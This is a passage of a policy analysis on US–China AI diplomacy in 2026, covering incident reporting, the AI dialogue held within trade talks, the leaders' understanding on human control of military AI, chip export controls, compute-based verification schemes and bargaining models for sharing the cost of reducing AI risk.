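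Without a definition, each government decides for itself what to report. Suppose an American company's AI system breaks into a Chinese network by accident. If the United States warned China, it would lose 10 points through embarrassment. If it kept quiet and China traced the intrusion, China might take it for an attack and retaliate, for a loss of 50 points. Warning China would be the better choice only if the chance of discovery was above 20 per cent. The channel should therefore work best for incidents that the other side would probably notice anyway. Other developers could learn just as much from a near-accident inside a laboratory, but a government has much less reason to report it.

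#### An AI dialogue inside the trade talks

China's Commerce Ministry described the September discussion as the two countries' first dialogue on AI under their economic and trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The officials who bargain over tariffs thus also lead the search for ways to reduce AI risks, with no split between the two tasks. Anything Bessent's team learns about China's worries may be useful to it in the trade talks. But the same officials can also trade across issues, for instance by offering lower tariffs in return for inspections. The United States excluded chip controls, which were probably the most valuable item for such a trade.

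On 10 November, Bessent described a fuller agenda. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes him as expecting the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and keeping them under human control. This exchange would be mostly joint problem-solving, since a country can explain how it tests a model without publishing the results. It may still hesitate to explain its best tests, because they show which capabilities it worries about and which it may have missed.

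President Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that their written statements did not include this agreement. The Chinese state news agency gave a more general account, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), in which Xi urged both countries to "ensure that AI remains under human control".

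The understanding is wider than the one Xi reached with President Biden in November 2024, which covered decisions to use nuclear weapons, but it is also much vaguer. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* asks whether a commander could approve a whole operation or would have to confirm each strike. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar. Neither government had to reveal anything about its weapons to agree, which helps explain why they agreed so quickly.

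UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that the next round of the AI dialogue was due on 27 November and that preparations were under way within the trade mechanism. It remains unclear whether the meeting took place as planned or what it produced. Three days before the scheduled date, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri proposed in a Caixin commentary, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), that the dialogue next discuss the duties developers must fulfil before they release a system. This follows naturally from exchanging test methods, but it would bring back distributive bargaining, because a mandatory test burdens a developer that is about to release a product more than one that is still a year away.

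#### Access to chips

The United States has meanwhile decided much of the question of access alone. It has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022, and in November 2026 it acted to stop Chinese companies from renting such chips in other countries' data centres. In early December, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman warned against a "technological iron curtain", according to Gulf News' *China warns US against imposing a 'technological iron curtain' through export curbs*. China has proposed its own export controls on Chinese AI tools that can hack or were trained on sensitive data.

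These controls make Chinese officials less likely to be candid about capability. According to Gulf News, the latest restrictions have reportedly slowed some Chinese models. A Chinese negotiator who admitted this would tell the Americans that the controls work, but one who described impressive progress would strengthen the case for tightening them. American negotiators have a similar problem. If they stress how dangerous their newest systems are, they support China's argument for common limits, but they also reveal how far ahead they are.

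The dispute has not ended the talks. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that the two presidents expect to meet again at the Group of 20 summit in Miami in December, and that their governments have extended their trade truce until 10 January 2027. George Chen, a partner at the consultancy The Asia Group, told the newspaper that the two sides might begin with something easier, such as farm trade, to build trust. That could help, though trust built through farm trade may not extend to military secrets.

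### Verifying limits without exposing secrets

A promise to limit AI development is worth little if nobody can check it. Most proposals for checking begin with chips, because training the most capable systems takes very large numbers of them, a few companies make the best ones, and big data centres are hard to hide. AI models are harder to track because they are files that anyone with access can copy.

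Yonadav Shavit described one method in 2023. It has four main steps:

1. Inspectors keep track of who owns large numbers of advanced chips.
2. Each chip occasionally records a short code, a kind of fingerprint, computed from the model it is training.
3. The developer keeps a record of how it trained each model, including the data and the settings.
4. Inspectors take the codes from a sample of chips and repeat small parts of the training to see whether the record produces the same codes.

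Inspectors could learn almost nothing about the model from the codes alone, but a great deal from the record. Shavit therefore suggests that they examine the record on computers that both sides trust, and take away only a finding on whether the developer followed the rules. The arrangement resembles the green and red lights for plutonium and raises the same worry about tampering.

The count of chips also has to be nearly complete, because inspectors can't take samples from chips they don't know about. Gulf News reports that Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, told a congressional hearing in December 2026 that he believed people were smuggling computers with his company's chips. Developers may also find ways to do more with fewer chips, so a limit on computing power that is strict today could become too loose within a few years, and the parties would have to bargain again to adjust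 it.

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, argues that an arms agreement needs enough openness to reveal cheating but not so much that it weakens the inspected country. Suppose a limit is worth 10 points to each of two countries that keep it. A country that cheats gets 16 points if it is not caught and none if it is, because the agreement then collapses. On average, a country gains nothing by cheating if the chance of discovery is at least 37.5 per cent. If inspections that thorough also expose secrets worth 12 points, neither country will sign. If an equally thorough method exposes secrets worth only 4 points, each country gains 6 points overall by signing.

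The fear of losing secrets has some basis. American newspapers revealed in 1999 that the United States had used United Nations weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on Iraqi communications. Inspectors checking compliance with an AI agreement would be entering data centres that also serve banks, hospitals and the armed forces. AI is spread through the economy, and outsiders cannot easily tell its military uses from its civilian ones. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argued in 2023 that arms control is especially difficult when a technology has both these features.

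The rule on human involvement in military decisions would be even harder to verify. An inspector could see that a weapon has a button for human approval, but not whether an officer thinks before pressing it. An army can also change the software after the inspector has left.

Joint work on these verification methods could be a good place to start, because a country can help design a tamper-proof device without disclosing how many chips it owns or how capable its models are. Cheaper and less intrusive methods would increase the joint gains from almost any limit. Conditional disclosure would then help with the remaining secrets, if the parties could bind themselves as firmly as the theory requires. But a government that expects to be ahead and does not want a limit has reason to delay this work, because it can foresee that better methods would make a limit practical.

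### Whether a common danger makes division secondary

Many people who warn about advanced AI think the size of the danger changes the negotiating problem. In November 2026, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote that it was hard to imagine humanity keeping control of a system a thousand times more capable than people in every field, VOA reports. If that is right, the country that builds such a system first may lose as much as the others. A lead would then be worth little, and governments should care much more about stopping the race than about their position in it.

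Two earlier agreements give this argument some support. After the Chernobyl nuclear accident of April 1986, the Soviet government said nothing for two days, until after workers at a Swedish power station had detected the radiation. Five months later, governments adopted a convention that requires countries to report such accidents promptly if the radiation could harm other countries. The United States and the Soviet Union had already agreed in 1971 to warn each other of accidents that might involve a nuclear explosion. In both cases, distrustful rivals quickly saw the advantage of sharing a narrow kind of information.

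But a common danger does not determine who should bear the cost of avoiding it. Suppose A and B would each lose 100 points in a disaster, and a joint slowdown would reduce its probability from 20 to 5 per cent. The slowdown is then worth 15 points on average to each. If it costs a total of 20 points in lost business, neither will bear more than 15, so A's share can be anything from 5 to 15. If the slowdown instead reduced the probability from 45 to 5 per cent, it would be worth 40 points to each. Either would then rather bear the whole cost than have no agreement, so A's share could be anything from 0 to 20. The greater danger makes agreement more valuable, but it also widens the range over which they can bargain.

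Delay also does more harm when the danger is greater, so both sides have stronger reasons to settle. But the side that seems less afraid can leave more of the burden to the other, as in the earlier example of a cut in pollution, so each government has a reason to sound unconcerned. According to VOA, President Trump has called the technology "almost completely good" while adding that it has some bad elements and needs watching. He may mean it, but others cannot tell whether he is sincere or bargaining.

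They also cannot easily tell a sincere warning from an attempt to keep a lead. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, two leading American developers, published essays on 30 November 2026 that urged more caution in developing AI. According to DonanımHaber, Gong Ke responded that scientific evidence and market conditions should guide progress, not appeals from powerful people with their own interests. Yet Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who moderated the same forum, agreed that AI systems had begun to help build better AI systems, and the Chinese experts favoured working with the United States on safety. They accepted much of the description of the danger but rejected the proposed division of the burden.

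Independent evidence can narrow the disagreement about danger, as it did over the ozone layer, which makes pretence harder. But it cannot settle whether to adopt a pause that preserves America's lead or a limit that lets China catch up. The nuclear agreements left comparable questions open. The Chernobyl convention did not specify which reactors a country had to close, and the 1971 agreement did not limit anyone's missiles. The United States and the Soviet Union needed two and a half years of talks to agree on their first missile limits, although both already knew what a nuclear war would do to them.
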